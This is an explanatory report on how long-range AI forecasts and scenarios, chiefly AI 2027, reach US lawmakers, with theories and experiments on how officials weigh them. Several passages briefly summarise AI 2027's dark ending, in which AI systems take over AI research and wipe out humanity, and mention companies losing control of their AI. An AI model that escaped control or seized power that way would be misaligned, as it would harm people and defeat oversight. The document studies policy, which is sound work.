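# How long-range AI forecasts and scenarios influence lawmakers

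## What AI forecasts are and how they reach lawmakers

In April 2025 Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues published *AI 2027*, a story that gives dates for its events. In it, AI systems take over the work of improving AI and, in the darker of two endings, wipe out humanity. US Vice President JD Vance read it, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). The lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, is a former OpenAI researcher who now runs a small nonprofit called the AI Futures Project. On 30 September 2026 he testified to a Senate subcommittee, then posted his remarks as *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*.

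Academics, AI companies, professional forecasters and campaigners all publish predictions about advanced AI, and many of them hope governments will act on these predictions. Lawmakers have a reason to pay attention, because laws take a long time to write and a legislature that waits for a technology to arrive may have little left to decide. The predictions come in several forms that are easy to confuse. A *forecast* is a statement of how likely an event is, or when it will happen, that someone can later check. A *scenario* describes one possible future in detail, and its writers may or may not think it is the most likely one. A *timeline* is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level of ability.

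Forecasts most often concern *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), which usually means AI that does most economically valuable mental work at least as well as people. People use the term loosely, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the policy research organisation RAND, lists eight related targets. *Superintelligence* means AI that is better than the best humans at nearly every mental task. Many forecasters watch most closely for *automated AI research*, in which AI systems do the work of developing their successors, because each generation could then build the next one faster.

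### Surveys, panels, models and stories

An expert survey asks people who work on AI when they expect some milestone. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers in the autumn of 2023, all of whom had published at one of six leading venues the year before. For each milestone, a respondent gave three years, each paired with a probability. The team fitted a smooth curve to each person's three points and averaged the curves to get a probability for each date. Grace and colleagues present the result as evidence of what researchers believe, and they warn that experts in AI research may have no particular skill at forecasting.

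Prediction markets and forecasting platforms draw on a wider crowd and reward accurate forecasts with money or a public score. They make explicit predictions and have a track record. Sarma and colleagues report that the pooled forecasts on Metaculus, the best-known platform for AI questions, have shown strong calibration on questions that have since resolved. Forecasts are well calibrated when their probabilities match how often the events happen, so that about 70 of every 100 events given a 70 percent chance occur. Most of that record concerns well-specified, short-term questions, and it may not carry over to unprecedented events. Platforms also need exact criteria for deciding whether a forecast came true. One Metaculus question on AGI required a system that could withstand an interrogator's attempts to expose it as a machine and could assemble a car after a demonstration, according to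 The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*.

A forecasting panel is a fixed group of people who are asked the same questions repeatedly, so a lawmaker's office can see whether their opinions are changing. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the Forecasting Research Institute (2026) reported answers from AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", who have strong records on earlier forecasting questions. The panel also answers new questions every month.

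A quantitative model derives a date from measured or estimated inputs. Some start from the growth of computing power, and others from *time horizon*, the length of task an AI can complete at a set success rate. Task length is measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In May 2026 METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, estimated that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had a time horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes at an 80 percent success rate.

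Kokotajlo's group has since given more weight to a different input, how much AI speeds up programmers at AI companies. The simplest version of the method in its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) assumes that programmers with AI now work twice as fast as they would without it, a gain of 1 over unaided work, and that this gain doubles every five months. It also assumes that at twenty times the unaided speed, a gain of 19, the leading company would sooner fire its human programmers than give up AI for coding. Going from 1 to 19 takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which gives a date of spring 2028 when counted from summer 2026. These assumptions are Kokotajlo's middle guesses. If today's speed is instead 1.04 times the unaided speed, which he treats as something like a lower bound, the same calculation gives about 44 months and a date in 2030.

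The full model has more components, and its authors then adjust the output by judgement. Eli Lifland, for instance, moves his date later to allow for undiscovered mistakes in the model. All the dates assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible and that no government intervenes to slow it, so they don't account for the effect of any such intervention a lawmaker may be considering.

Some scenarios are narratives that tell a story about the future. The *AI 2027* team wrote its story one period at a time, then threw the draft away and started over. It drew on comments from more than 100 people and on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which players role-play a crisis and make decisions as it unfolds. Narrative scenarios are not always meant as predictions, but Kokotajlo and colleagues did mean to predict. They gave their goal as "predictive accuracy" and said that the story was not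 a recommendation. Scott Alexander, the blogger who rewrote the text to make it readable, was more guarded. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, he suggested thinking of it as an "80th percentile fast scenario", which would mean that events had roughly a four in five chance of going more slowly.

In July 2026 the same group published *AI 2040*, which is a proposal rather than a new forecast. Axios describes it as a plan to delay superintelligence until 2040 by slowing research, requiring AI companies to be more open, and spreading power across more firms and countries. Lawfare, a national security law outlet, discussed it on a podcast as an example of "scenario scrutiny", the practice of testing a policy by writing out in detail how it might work.

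### How the question changes the date

The table sets out several answers to what a hurried reader might take for a single question.

| Whose answer | What has to happen | Even odds by |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, September 2026 | AI systems do the whole of AI research | end of 2028 |
| Metaculus users, early 2026, in Sarma and colleagues | A system meets the platform's own criteria for AGI | about 2033 |
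| Grace and colleagues, 2023 survey | Unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | 2047 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts, spring 2026 | Most of the panel agree that AI on sale outperforms a top-tenth professional at nearly all non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 survey | Machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers | 2116 |

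Some of this spread reflects disagreement about AI, and some reflects when people answered. Much of the rest comes from wording, as the survey by Grace and colleagues shows. They asked one question about tasks and another about occupations, and in both they told respondents to consider feasibility and ignore adoption. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that beat people at every task should already beat them at every occupation, or very nearly. Yet the median answer was 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations.

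Grace and colleagues do not know what accounts for the gap. They point out that only the question about tasks came with an instruction to assume no major disruption to science. The question about occupations came after others about truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and thinking through particular jobs may have made people more cautious. Some respondents may also have ignored the instruction to leave out economic deployment and imagined machines actually replacing everyone. The RAND review shows how easy it is to read the question that way. In a summary meant for policymakers, Sarma and colleagues describe the 2116 figure as requiring economic deployment.

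Even the form of the answer affects the forecast. Half of the respondents named the year by which a milestone would reach a given probability, and half gave the probability that it would happen by a given year. For machines outperforming people at every task, the midpoint was 17 years away when respondents named the year and 34 years away when they gave the probability. Grace and colleagues do not know which form is more accurate, so they weighted the two equally.

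The panel's median date of 2050 assumes that the event happens before 2100, and the median expert gave that an 80 percent chance. This implies a chance of about 40 percent by 2050, half of the 80 percent, with even odds some years later. The estimate is rough because it combines medians from different questions. The headline "Experts expect AGI by 2050" would be fair but slightly inaccurate.

### The likeliest year and the median year

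A forecast of this kind spreads its probability over many years. People commonly summarize it with either the *modal year*, which is the most likely year for the event, or the *median year*, by which the event is as likely as not to have happened.

Suppose a forecaster gives some milestone an 8 percent chance of arriving in 2026, 16 percent in 2027, 14 percent in 2028, 11 percent in 2029 and 9 percent in 2030, with the remaining 42 percent for later years or never. Her modal year is 2027, since no other single year has as much as 16 percent. Her median year is 2030, because the chance that the milestone has arrived is 49 percent by the end of 2029 and 58 percent by the end of 2030. She can truthfully give either year as her forecast. She gives only a 24 percent chance that the milestone will arrive by the end of 2027, so she would have no reason to be embarrassed if it didn't.

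The year in the title of *AI 2027* was the modal, or most likely, year. At publication, Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031, according to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. Kokotajlo's median later moved back about two years, to about 2030. Several newspapers compared the new median with the old modal year, which made the change look bigger than it was, and some implied that the group had been confident of 2027. The AI Futures Project concedes that it had not displayed its medians prominently. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of AI forecasts, announced that *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, and reported that Sriram Krishnan, a senior policy adviser at the White House, was angry at having been misled.

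### From an author to a bill

The most direct way for a forecast to reach a politician is for the politician to read it, as Vance did with *AI 2027*. In May 2025 the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat interviewed Kokotajlo, and the transcript is titled *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse*. Vance came on the same programme not long afterwards. "I actually read the paper of the guy that you had on," he told Douthat, as quoted in *SE Gyges' response to AI 2027*, adding that he had not listened to the interview. Vance did not name the paper, and the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* says only that he "appeared to reference" the scenario, but it is safe to infer that he meant *AI 2027*. It is less clear what he took from it. Gyges argues that people broadly received the story as a recommendation, and as a warning about competition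 with China more than about unsafe AI.

Most forecasts reach lawmakers indirectly. A think tank or campaign group shortens the forecast, attaches a request and takes it to the staff of a committee or an individual member. The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, found from interviews and a survey that committee staff often judge technical information, put members in touch with outside experts and make decisions on legislation. How an office receives the material depends partly on whether it already has a position. Faunalytics, which advises animal advocates, writes in *Congress Treats Science As A Rhetorical Tool* that staff look for science that supports their office's position, and that when the office has none, they lack the time, trusted contacts and material in a form they can use. It concludes that knowing the right staff member probably matters as much as the research does.

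Lawmakers also hear forecasts in private briefings, where the organiser chooses who speaks. Senator Bernie Sanders arranged a private one-hour briefing for 16 September 2026, at which senators of both parties would hear from the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute and Ajeya Cotra, an independent researcher. Stan noted in *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* (2026) that nobody from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta was on the programme.

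A hearing is public and leaves a transcript, but a witness gets little time to explain a probability. Kokotajlo's opening statement to the subcommittee lasted five minutes. The last place a forecast can reach is the text of a bill. In September 2026 Sanders announced a bill, sponsored in the House by Representative Greg Casar, that would ban "superintelligent AI" and pause advanced development until a federal regulator has set safety rules, according to Scripps News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup*. When a law uses a forecaster's term to ban AI systems, the definition of that term determines which systems are illegal.

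Some predictions skip some of these stages. That same month, three Anthropic researchers said publicly that AI had a greater than 10 percent chance of killing everyone within a decade, and within days Senator Josh Hawley cited them in an official letter to OpenAI, according to Common Dreams' *Hawley Probe Into AI Breakout Called an Important Step*.

### What an office can check

Very little of this gets a technical review inside Congress. According to figures in Good Authority's *Congress just doesn't know enough to do its job well. Here's why*, only 6 percent of senior staff in 2017 were very satisfied that members had the time and resources to understand and consider policy, and 15 percent were very satisfied that staff had the knowledge and skills to support them. The newsletter First Branch Forecast says in *CRS, AI, and Congress's Information Problem* that staff work under tremendous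 time pressure and will not search one agency's website after another.

Congress has its own researchers at the Congressional Research Service, which answered 75,000 individual requests in the 2024 fiscal year. But after members complained about its findings, its managers spent years steering analysts away from drawing conclusions, and a summary of other people's views does little to help lawmakers judge a forecast. The Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on technical questions, closed in the 1990s, when Speaker Newt Gingrich cut the legislature's staff.

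Congress's access to expertise has improved since. Washington Monthly's *How Congress Got Smart on Tech* (2023) reports that a technology team at the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, had grown to 150 full-time employees by 2023, including engineers and computer scientists. In surveys by the Congressional Management Foundation, the share of senior staff who were very satisfied with their access to nonpartisan expertise rose from 12 percent in 2022 to 32 percent in 2023, still a minority. A fact sheet for the proposed *Tech CONNECT Act of 2026* calls for a new office to direct members' questions to whichever agency can answer them, and invites members to sponsor the bill.

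A staff member can find out in an afternoon how a forecaster defines AGI, whether the date is a mode or a median, and what the forecaster assumes about government action. It is much harder to establish whether programmers at AI companies really work twice as fast with AI. Part of the evidence is a survey of one company's employees, and forecasters who study the question full time disagree. Hawley, who chaired the September hearing, said there that he did not know whether warnings of an existential threat were accurate, and argued for making companies liable for the damage their products do, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*.

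Few lawmakers are in a better position than that. They can dismiss a well-founded warning because it sounds like science fiction, and lose years when they could have acted. They can also trust an overconfident forecast because it comes with charts and a date, write laws around that date, and stop listening to forecasters when the date passes.

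## Theories of why lawmakers believe, ignore or over-trust a forecast

Most of the relevant theories come from outside AI. Psychologists developed some to explain errors of judgement, while political scientists and environmental researchers developed others to explain why governments act on some advice and not the rest. Each theory leads to a prediction about how lawmakers will respond to AI forecasts, and these predictions sometimes conflict.

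### Why a detailed story seems likelier

In July 1982, the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman surveyed 115 people, most of them professional analysts, at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the probability of both a Russian invasion of Poland and a complete suspension of relations. The second probability cannot be higher than the first, because any future with both events includes a suspension. Yet the average estimate was 0.14 percent for the suspension alone and 0.47 percent for both events.

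Tversky and Kahneman called this error the conjunction fallacy. They also found it among students, who rated a Californian earthquake that caused a deadly flood as more likely than a deadly flood in North America. In both cases the extra detail supplies a cause. People find it easier to judge how likely the effect is given the cause than how likely both are together, and the first probability, which is higher, seems to raise their answer. Each participant in these experiments saw only one version of the question, just as a lawmaker who reads a single scenario has no plainer version to compare it with.

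Each uncertain step added to a scenario makes the whole scenario less likely. If a scenario has ten steps, and each has an 80 percent chance of happening given that all the earlier ones did, the chance that all ten happen is 0.8 to the tenth power, or about 11 percent. At 90 percent a step it is about 35 percent, and at 70 percent it is about 3 percent. A reader who finds every step plausible has no particular reason to do this multiplication.

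The story may still be the most likely single path, even though the odds are eight to one against it. Kokotajlo said roughly this about *AI 2027* on the Lawfare podcast. It was the future that seemed most likely to his group, but the real one would probably differ in many ways. MIRI, a research institute that also warns of disaster from AI, criticises repeatedly choosing the most plausible next step in its *Thoughts on AI 2027*. People who plan building projects that way tend to finish late because they don't allow for delays.

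People disagree about how far to take the multiplication. In *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, Marcus supposed that the story's dark ending depends on eight conditions, gave each a 5 percent chance, and treated them as independent for simplicity. This put the probability of the dark ending at about 4 in 100 billion. But the conditions are surely not independent. For example, if AI systems were already doing most AI research, several of the later technical advances would become much more likely.

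The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this kind of mistake the multiple-stage fallacy. *The multiple stage fallacy* illustrates it with the election forecaster Nate Silver, who listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination and gave him a 50 percent chance at each, or less than 2 percent overall. After Trump had passed four of them, Silver's reasoning implied a 25 percent chance, while prediction markets put it at 74 percent. A candidate who has passed four stages is probably stronger than the forecaster thought, so his odds at the remaining stages should be higher. *Multiple stage fallacy*, on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety researchers, warns that readers who know about the conjunction fallacy may find such calculations especially persuasive. The blogger jefftk, in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, defends multiplying the probabilities as long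 as each one assumes that the earlier steps have gone the required way, as the ten-step example does.

A more basic reply is that a lawmaker seldom needs the whole story to come true. Suppose that a company could lose control of its AI in ten different ways, that each has a 3 percent chance, and that no two can happen together. The chance of losing control is then 30 percent, even though a scenario about any one of them almost certainly won't come true. Tversky and Kahneman also argued that scenario-based thinking favours an outcome that follows from one chain of likely steps over an equally probable outcome that can come about in many unlikely ways. A lawmaker could therefore overestimate the chance of a particular story about AI while underestimating the danger it illustrates.

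British officials use scenarios in a roughly similar way. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) describes five futures against which departments can test their policies. The office presents them as tools rather than predictions, expects the real future to mix elements of all five, and does not assess how likely each one is. To create the original set, it combined the two extremes of five uncertainties in all 32 possible ways and removed the implausible and incoherent combinations. Experts then voted on the remaining 13 and chose the five they found most diverse and informative. Someone who reads five scenarios has less reason to fixate on one, but gets no help in deciding how much effort each deserves.

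*AI 2027* is harder to defend this way, because its authors at AI Futures Project meant it as a prediction. The group's later paper, *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*, acknowledges that writing a scenario can make its authors overconfident, since people rate easily imagined events as more likely. It adds that a story does not show which parts its authors are sure of, and that few writers would interrupt one to say that the government takes over AGI "with 38% probability".

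Small changes to a question can reduce the error. In another of Tversky and Kahneman's experiments, students estimated the percentage of men who had had a heart attack and the percentage who were over 55 and had had one. The second figure was higher in 65 percent of students' answers. When the researchers asked for numbers out of 100 men instead, 25 percent of students made the mistake, and only 11 percent did when also asked how many of the 100 were over 55. A committee could borrow the method by asking a witness in how many of 100 futures each step of a scenario happens, and in how many all the steps happen.

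### Three tests of usable advice

Governments also ignore sound forecasts. In *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries*, Cash, Clark and colleagues (2002) looked for the reasons in water management, fisheries, crop research and El Niño forecasting. They concluded that advice influences decisions only if the people receiving it find it credible, salient and legitimate, all three. *Credibility* means that they find it scientifically plausible and trust its source. *Salience* means that it bears on a decision they face and arrives when they can use it. *Legitimacy* means that they think the process was fair and took account of the people affected.

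El Niño forecasting shows the difference that an organisation linking forecasters and users can make. In the Pacific islands, a centre founded in 1994 brought climate modellers together with water managers, farmers and emergency officials. The users explained what they needed, and their local data went into forecasts specific enough to predict rainfall on one side of an island. Southern Africa had no comparable body. An institute in New York filled part of this role but struggled as an outsider. Farmers received forecasts late, did not know how to interpret them, and may not have had the means to act on them.

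*AI 2027* is partly salient to lawmakers. Farmers need to know when rain will come as well as how much, and legislators can similarly use a forecast's date by comparing it with the time a bill takes to pass. But farmers also need to know what to plant, and the scenario came without recommendations. It also fits poorly with some existing agendas. The AI Futures Project argues that laws making AI companies liable for damage would do little once companies were racing to build a system they could not control. A senator who favours liability, such as Hawley, could respond by rethinking his bill or by ignoring the scenario.

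Cash and colleagues found that people who cannot evaluate information themselves judge its credibility "by proxy", by looking at who took part and whether they have been right before. *AI 2027* offers many such proxies. The AI Futures Project says that Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario for the years to 2026 held up well, and that Lifland ranks first on the all-time leaderboard of the RAND Forecasting Initiative. It also names dozens of reviewers, including the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio, and pays $100 to anyone who finds an error. These signs are stronger evidence that the authors are serious than that the scenario is right. Marcus, who is also listed as a reviewer, says he read a little of it in draft and calls the finished work fiction.

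A sceptical lawmaker would probably object most to the fairness of the process. A small nonprofit that takes donations ran it, and one of the authors had earlier founded an AI safety advocacy organisation. Still, congressional staffers, journalists and researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have taken part in the group's tabletop exercises, and the group offers $2,500 for a good rival scenario. Giving companies and officials a larger role might make the process look fairer, but it might also make the forecast look political. Cash and colleagues warn that efforts to improve one quality often damage another.

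Researchers disagree about the three tests. Dunn and Laing (2017), in *Policy-makers perspectives on credibility, relevance and legitimacy (CRELE)*, argued that the tests reflect what scientists care about. In more than 70 interviews, policymakers in the urban water sector cared most about whether research was applicable, comprehensive, well timed and accessible, and much less about credibility and legitimacy. Tangney (2017), in *What use is CRELE?*, replied that such interviews cannot settle a framework's worth, and that the original tests, though flawed, at least point to the right priorities for public decisions.

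Both could be right, because Dunn and Laing were describing what officials say they use and Tangney was defending what they ought to use. That would be bad for AI policy, since a weak forecast that was readable and well timed would have more influence than a careful one that arrived late. But water officials can often learn fairly soon whether advice worked, so they may be a poor guide to Congress. Cash and colleagues also softened their claim. *Knowledge systems for sustainable development* (2003) describes advice with all three qualities as more likely to be effective, which allows for advice that succeeds with only two.

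### Waiting for an event

The political scientist John Kingdon offered a different explanation of timing. He described three streams that run through government largely independently of one another. They are the problems officials feel they must deal with, the proposals specialists have worked out, and politics, including elections and the public mood. Major change becomes possible when the three come together in a *policy window*, which may soon close. *Policy entrepreneurs* are people who spend their time and money trying to bring the streams together.

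This theory predicts that an AI forecast will change little when it appears, because it describes a problem that nobody has had yet. After a serious accident, or a security breach like the one senators questioned OpenAI about in 2026, the problem is a present one, and lawmakers look for a ready-made proposal. A forecast could therefore have its main effect years after publication, through a bill that it inspired. Lawmakers' silence before then would not show that they disbelieved the forecast.

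A law passed during a window may also be a poor match for the event that opened it. For example, a breach of a company's computers might help to pass a bill about runaway superintelligence. In the most worrying case, the first event large enough to open a window is the disaster the law was meant to prevent.

Cairney (2018), in *Three habits of successful policy entrepreneurs*, argues that the metaphor of streams and windows, usually praised for its flexibility, is too flexible, and that most scholars who use it describe it superficially and struggle to apply it systematically. Cairney and Jones (2016), in *Kingdon's Multiple Streams Approach*, attribute its popularity partly to its intuitive appeal and to how little researchers need to know to start using it. Researchers can use such a theory to explain any outcome, by saying that a window opened when an AI law passes or that the streams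 never met when one fails. To test the theory, they would have to name the event and the proposal in advance.

### Near dates and distant dates

Construal level theory, developed by the psychologists Yaacov Trope and Nira Liberman, holds that the more distant an event feels, the more abstractly people think about it. For example, people think of moving house as a fresh start when the move is a year away, but think about boxes and a van when it is a week away. Events can also feel distant because they would happen in a faraway place, to other people, or only in unlikely circumstances.

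The theory seems to imply that short timelines are more likely to move people to act, because they raise concrete problems, which are easier to act on. If AGI might arrive in 2028, a lawmaker would probably start to think about particular agencies, jobs and votes, whereas a date of 2050 may leave only a general impression that technology will change society. Campaigners would then have a reason to stress the earliest date they could defend, whether or not it was their best estimate.

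But the theory also gives a reason for doubt, because people tend to judge a distant choice by whether the result is desirable and a near one by whether it is feasible. A senator might endorse an international treaty on AI for 2045 but, if asked to support one for next year, think of the inspectors, the lobbyists and the committee's timetable. A date can also sound too early to be believed, in which case 2028 might feel more remote than 2040. *AI 2027* cannot settle the question, because it combined an early date with a lot of detail, and detail makes events feel concrete whenever they are due. An experiment to test the effect of the date would have to change only the date.

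### What a small probability justifies

A lawmaker can believe that a disaster is unlikely and still have good reason to legislate. In the simplest version of the calculation, she should act if

probability × share of the harm avoided × size of the harm > cost of acting.

Suppose the disaster would do 1,000 units of harm, and a law costing 10 units would prevent 20 percent of it. If the probability of the disaster is 10 percent, the law's expected benefit is 0.10 × 0.20 × 1,000, or 20 units, which is more than its cost. If the probability is 2 percent, the expected benefit falls to 4 units, which is less than the cost. The break-even probability is 5 percent.

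On these figures, the gap between a 10 percent and a 40 percent risk forecast, though large, makes no difference to whether this law is worth passing. The exact year forecast for AGI may also matter less than the headlines suggest. Sarma and colleagues think the difference between AGI in 2027 and AGI in 2030 has limited practical consequence for decision-makers, compared with the broad shift towards earlier forecasts. That is fair for general preparation, though three years could decide whether a particular law takes effect in time.

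A forecast usually gives the first number in the formula, the probability of the event, but not the second, the share of the harm that the law would avoid. Sarma and colleagues give this as one reason decision-makers have underused forecasts, because a 20 percent chance of some event does not tell them whether anything they do would change it. If the law in the example avoided only 2 percent of the harm, the break-even probability would rise from 5 to 50 percent, so a lawmaker who fully accepted the forecast could still reasonably vote against the bill.

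All of these inputs are guesses, and the answer can depend on the least certain one. If the harm is 100 times larger, as someone worried about human extinction might well say, the break-even point falls to 0.05 percent, and almost any fear would justify the law. Sarma and colleagues make the same complaint about arguments that stress the great harm of being unprepared, which people can use to defend nearly any amount of precaution.

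A badly designed law can also cause harm. Sarma and colleagues list several possibilities, including compliance costs that small companies cannot afford, barriers to openly released AI that leave power with a few large developers, and limits on defensive uses of AI. Some of this harm would be invisible, because nobody can count research that never began. If the harm came to 15 units in the example, the law's expected benefit would have to reach 25 units rather than 10. The break-even probability would then be 12.5 percent, so a 10 percent risk would no longer justify the law. The second input could even be negative. A law that held back careful developers while careless ones overtook them would increase the expected harm, and no probability, however high, could justify it.

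These objections are strongest against expensive or irreversible measures. Sarma and colleagues recommend starting with investments that would be useful in many futures, such as government staff who can test AI systems. Such investments would still be worthwhile if AGI did not arrive until 2050.

### Forecasts that change the outcome

Forecasts about people and companies, unlike weather forecasts, can change what they describe. The calculation leaves out this property, known as *reflexivity*. Moore's law is the standard example. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, observed that the number of components on a computer chip was doubling at a regular rate. The observation became a target because chip companies expected their rivals to keep up with it and invested to avoid falling behind. The American industry association also used it as a baseline for planning. Moore called it "more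 or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", as quoted by Sarma and colleagues.

Marcus thinks that *AI 2027* has a similar effect. He argues that companies trying to raise money benefit when outsiders announce that AGI is close, and that a story about a race with China encourages hawks in both countries to spend more on winning it. A warning meant to slow the race would then speed it up. This is plausible, but the size of the effect is unknown because nobody can observe what investors and officials would have done without the scenario. The comparison with Moore's law also has limits. Chip companies controlled what the law predicted, and their engineers delivered it for decades. A published date for AGI may attract money and talent, but it cannot guarantee any breakthrough that is still missing.

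Reflexivity can also make a forecast defeat itself. If lawmakers heed a warning and prevent the disaster, the warning may look false afterwards, which is the *prevention problem*. Suppose a forecaster gives a disaster a 30 percent chance and a critic gives it 1 percent. If lawmakers do nothing and no disaster follows, the critic looks somewhat better, having given that outcome a 99 percent chance when the forecaster gave it 70 percent. But if a law removes two-thirds of whatever risk there was, the critic should put the chance of no disaster at over 99 percent and the forecaster should put it at 90 percent. The absence of a disaster is then very weak evidence about who was right, but the public may remember only that the predicted disaster never came.

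The AI Futures Project's dates have this problem because the group assumes that no government steps in to slow AI down. If one did, and AGI came later than forecast, the delay alone would not prove the forecast wrong. But the same reasoning could excuse almost any failed prediction. A forecaster who claims that a warning was heeded should be able to name the measure that made the difference, say when it took effect, and explain how it interrupted the predicted events. Predictions for the period before then can be checked as usual.

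## Experiments on how officials and voters respond to forecasts

Researchers can test whether stories persuade people more than statistics, or whether near dates alarm them more than distant ones, by randomly assigning people different messages and comparing their responses. Random assignment means the groups otherwise differ only by chance, so a clear difference in the responses is probably an effect of the message. Officials are hard to recruit for experiments, and much of the useful evidence comes from ordinary voters or from forecasts about the climate and the economy. Six studies come closest to showing how a lawmaker would react to a forecast of advanced AI.

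### Getting an office to click

Schiff and Schiff (2023), in *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting*, tested whether a technical subject calls for technical evidence, as people who work on AI policy tend to assume. In late 2021, about a year before ChatGPT's release, they and an AI think tank emailed about 7,300 US state legislative offices. Each office received one of six emails, chosen at random.

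Two of the emails told a story and two offered expert information with fact sheets. The last two, which served as the control, gave only background on the think tank and a link to its website. Within each pair, one email stressed economic and technological competition and the other stressed ethics. One story was about growing rivalry between the United States and China, and the other was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition software. The emails also invited legislators to a webinar that December.

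Schiff and Schiff then counted the offices that clicked on the links, registered for the webinar or attended it. Expert information raised this engagement by 28 percent relative to the control emails, and stories raised it by 34 percent. If 10 of every 100 offices had responded to the control email, for example, about 13 of every 100 would have responded to either of the others, and those two would have differed by less than one office in 100. Roughly 2,400 offices received each kind of email, so chance could easily produce a difference that small, and Schiff and Schiff treat stories and expert information as equally effective.

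The ethical emails did as well as the economic ones among legislators of both parties. Offices were more likely to respond if they were in states with little experience of AI policy, or in legislatures with more staff and longer sessions. The second pattern limits email as a way to inform lawmakers, because the legislatures with the fewest other sources of information respond least.

In an article about the experiment, Schiff and Schiff describe stories as at least as persuasive as expert information, but "persuasive" is too strong a word for what they measured. An office might click on a link because the legislator is worried about AI, because she wants to know what the other side is reading, or because an assistant collects everything on technology. An office could click for any of these reasons without anyone changing their mind, and interest in a webinar doesn't show how a legislator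 would vote.

Unlike *AI 2027*, the stories described a past wrongful arrest and a rivalry already under way, so a reader did not have to believe any prediction to find them interesting. A scenario in which AI systems take over their own development in a few years might attract more clicks because it is more dramatic, or fewer because it sounds like fiction. In the experiment, legislators' offices looked at plain expert information about AI nearly as readily as at stories, so a forecaster who dislikes writing fiction would probably not lose much attention by sending a short factual summary.

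### Asking officials to think further ahead

For *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) surveyed local officials in 2022 and 2023. They showed a randomly chosen group a prompt about long-term effects, which mentioned neither AI nor any forecast, and compared that group's opinions of AI's impact up to 2100 with everyone else's. This comes close to testing whether officials neglect long-range risks simply because nobody asks them to think about the long term.

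The prompt made no statistically significant difference to opinion. The team estimated the shift at 0.120 on its scale in one version of the analysis and 0.126 in another, with *p*-values of 0.127 and 0.107. A *p*-value is the chance of an estimate at least this far from zero if the prompt did nothing, and researchers usually call an effect significant only when that chance is below 0.05.

This result does not rule out an effect. The first estimate and its *p*-value imply a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly −0.03 to 0.27, so the true effect could be zero or more than twice the estimate. A larger survey might have found a small effect. The prompt also gave officials no new information, such as a date or a probability, and no reason to change their minds about AI, so their answers cannot show how they would have responded to a forecast. At most, the experiment suggests that a general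 reminder about the future is not enough to change officials' opinions of AI by much.

### How far climate negotiators moved

Experiments in which officials saw a real forecast are found only outside AI. In one, *COP21 climate negotiators’ responses to climate model forecasts*, Bosetti, Weber and colleagues interviewed 217 policymakers from more than 100 countries at the 2015 United Nations climate talks in Paris. More than half were negotiators, and eight of those led their delegations. Like AI forecasts, climate forecasts look decades ahead and rely on models that give different results.

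The interviewers first asked policymakers how much the world would warm by 2100 if countries carried out the pledges they had made for the talks. Each policymaker gave probabilities for four ranges: less than 2°C, 2 to 3°C, 3 to 4°C and more than 4°C. Most gave 2 to 3°C the highest probability. The median probability for staying below 2°C was only 8 percent, although the agreement reached at the talks aimed to keep warming well below 2°C.

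The interviewers then described a scenario in which global emissions stayed roughly constant for the rest of the century. They showed each policymaker how much warming 30 climate models projected for that scenario and asked for the four probabilities again. About 19 percent of the policymakers adopted the models' forecast almost exactly, 61 percent moved towards it, and 18 percent changed none of their four answers.

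Most of those who moved did not move far. One way to describe such a change is with a weight, *w*:

new estimate = *w* × forecast + (1 − *w*) × old estimate.

Bosetti and colleagues found that policymakers generally gave the forecast less weight than their own earlier beliefs, which means a *w* below 0.5. For example, suppose a negotiator first gives a temperature range a 20 percent chance, sees a forecast that implies 60 percent, and then changes her answer to 30 percent. She has moved 10 of the 40 points toward the forecast, so her *w* is 0.25. If she had given the forecast and her own belief equal weight, *w* would have been 0.5 and she would have answered 40 percent.

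That could be reasonable. Bosetti and colleagues point out that someone who knows about the controversies over climate models may have grounds for relying on her own view. But the second question specified the path of emissions, so negotiators only had to estimate how the climate would respond, and few of them can have known more about that than the teams that built the 30 models.

A comparison with students also suggests that something other than a lack of knowledge limited how far the policymakers moved toward the forecasts. In 2016, the researchers repeated the main parts of the experiment with business students who had spent months preparing to play national delegates in a mock negotiation. The paper reports 113 students in its methods section but 140 in its main text. The students started with similar beliefs but moved closer to the models' forecasts, and 25 percent adopted the forecast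 almost exactly.

Bosetti and colleagues offer two explanations. First, the policymakers were more confident in their initial answers than the students (a median of 5 against 4 on a seven-point scale), and confident people tend to take less advice. Among policymakers who weren't negotiating, the most confident ended up furthest from the forecast. Confidence made no such difference among the negotiators, but they still stayed further from the forecast than the other policymakers. Second, the negotiators may have been reluctant, knowingly or not, to give a figure that conflicted with their country's bargaining position. A senator who has already announced an AI bill might respond to a new forecast in the same way.

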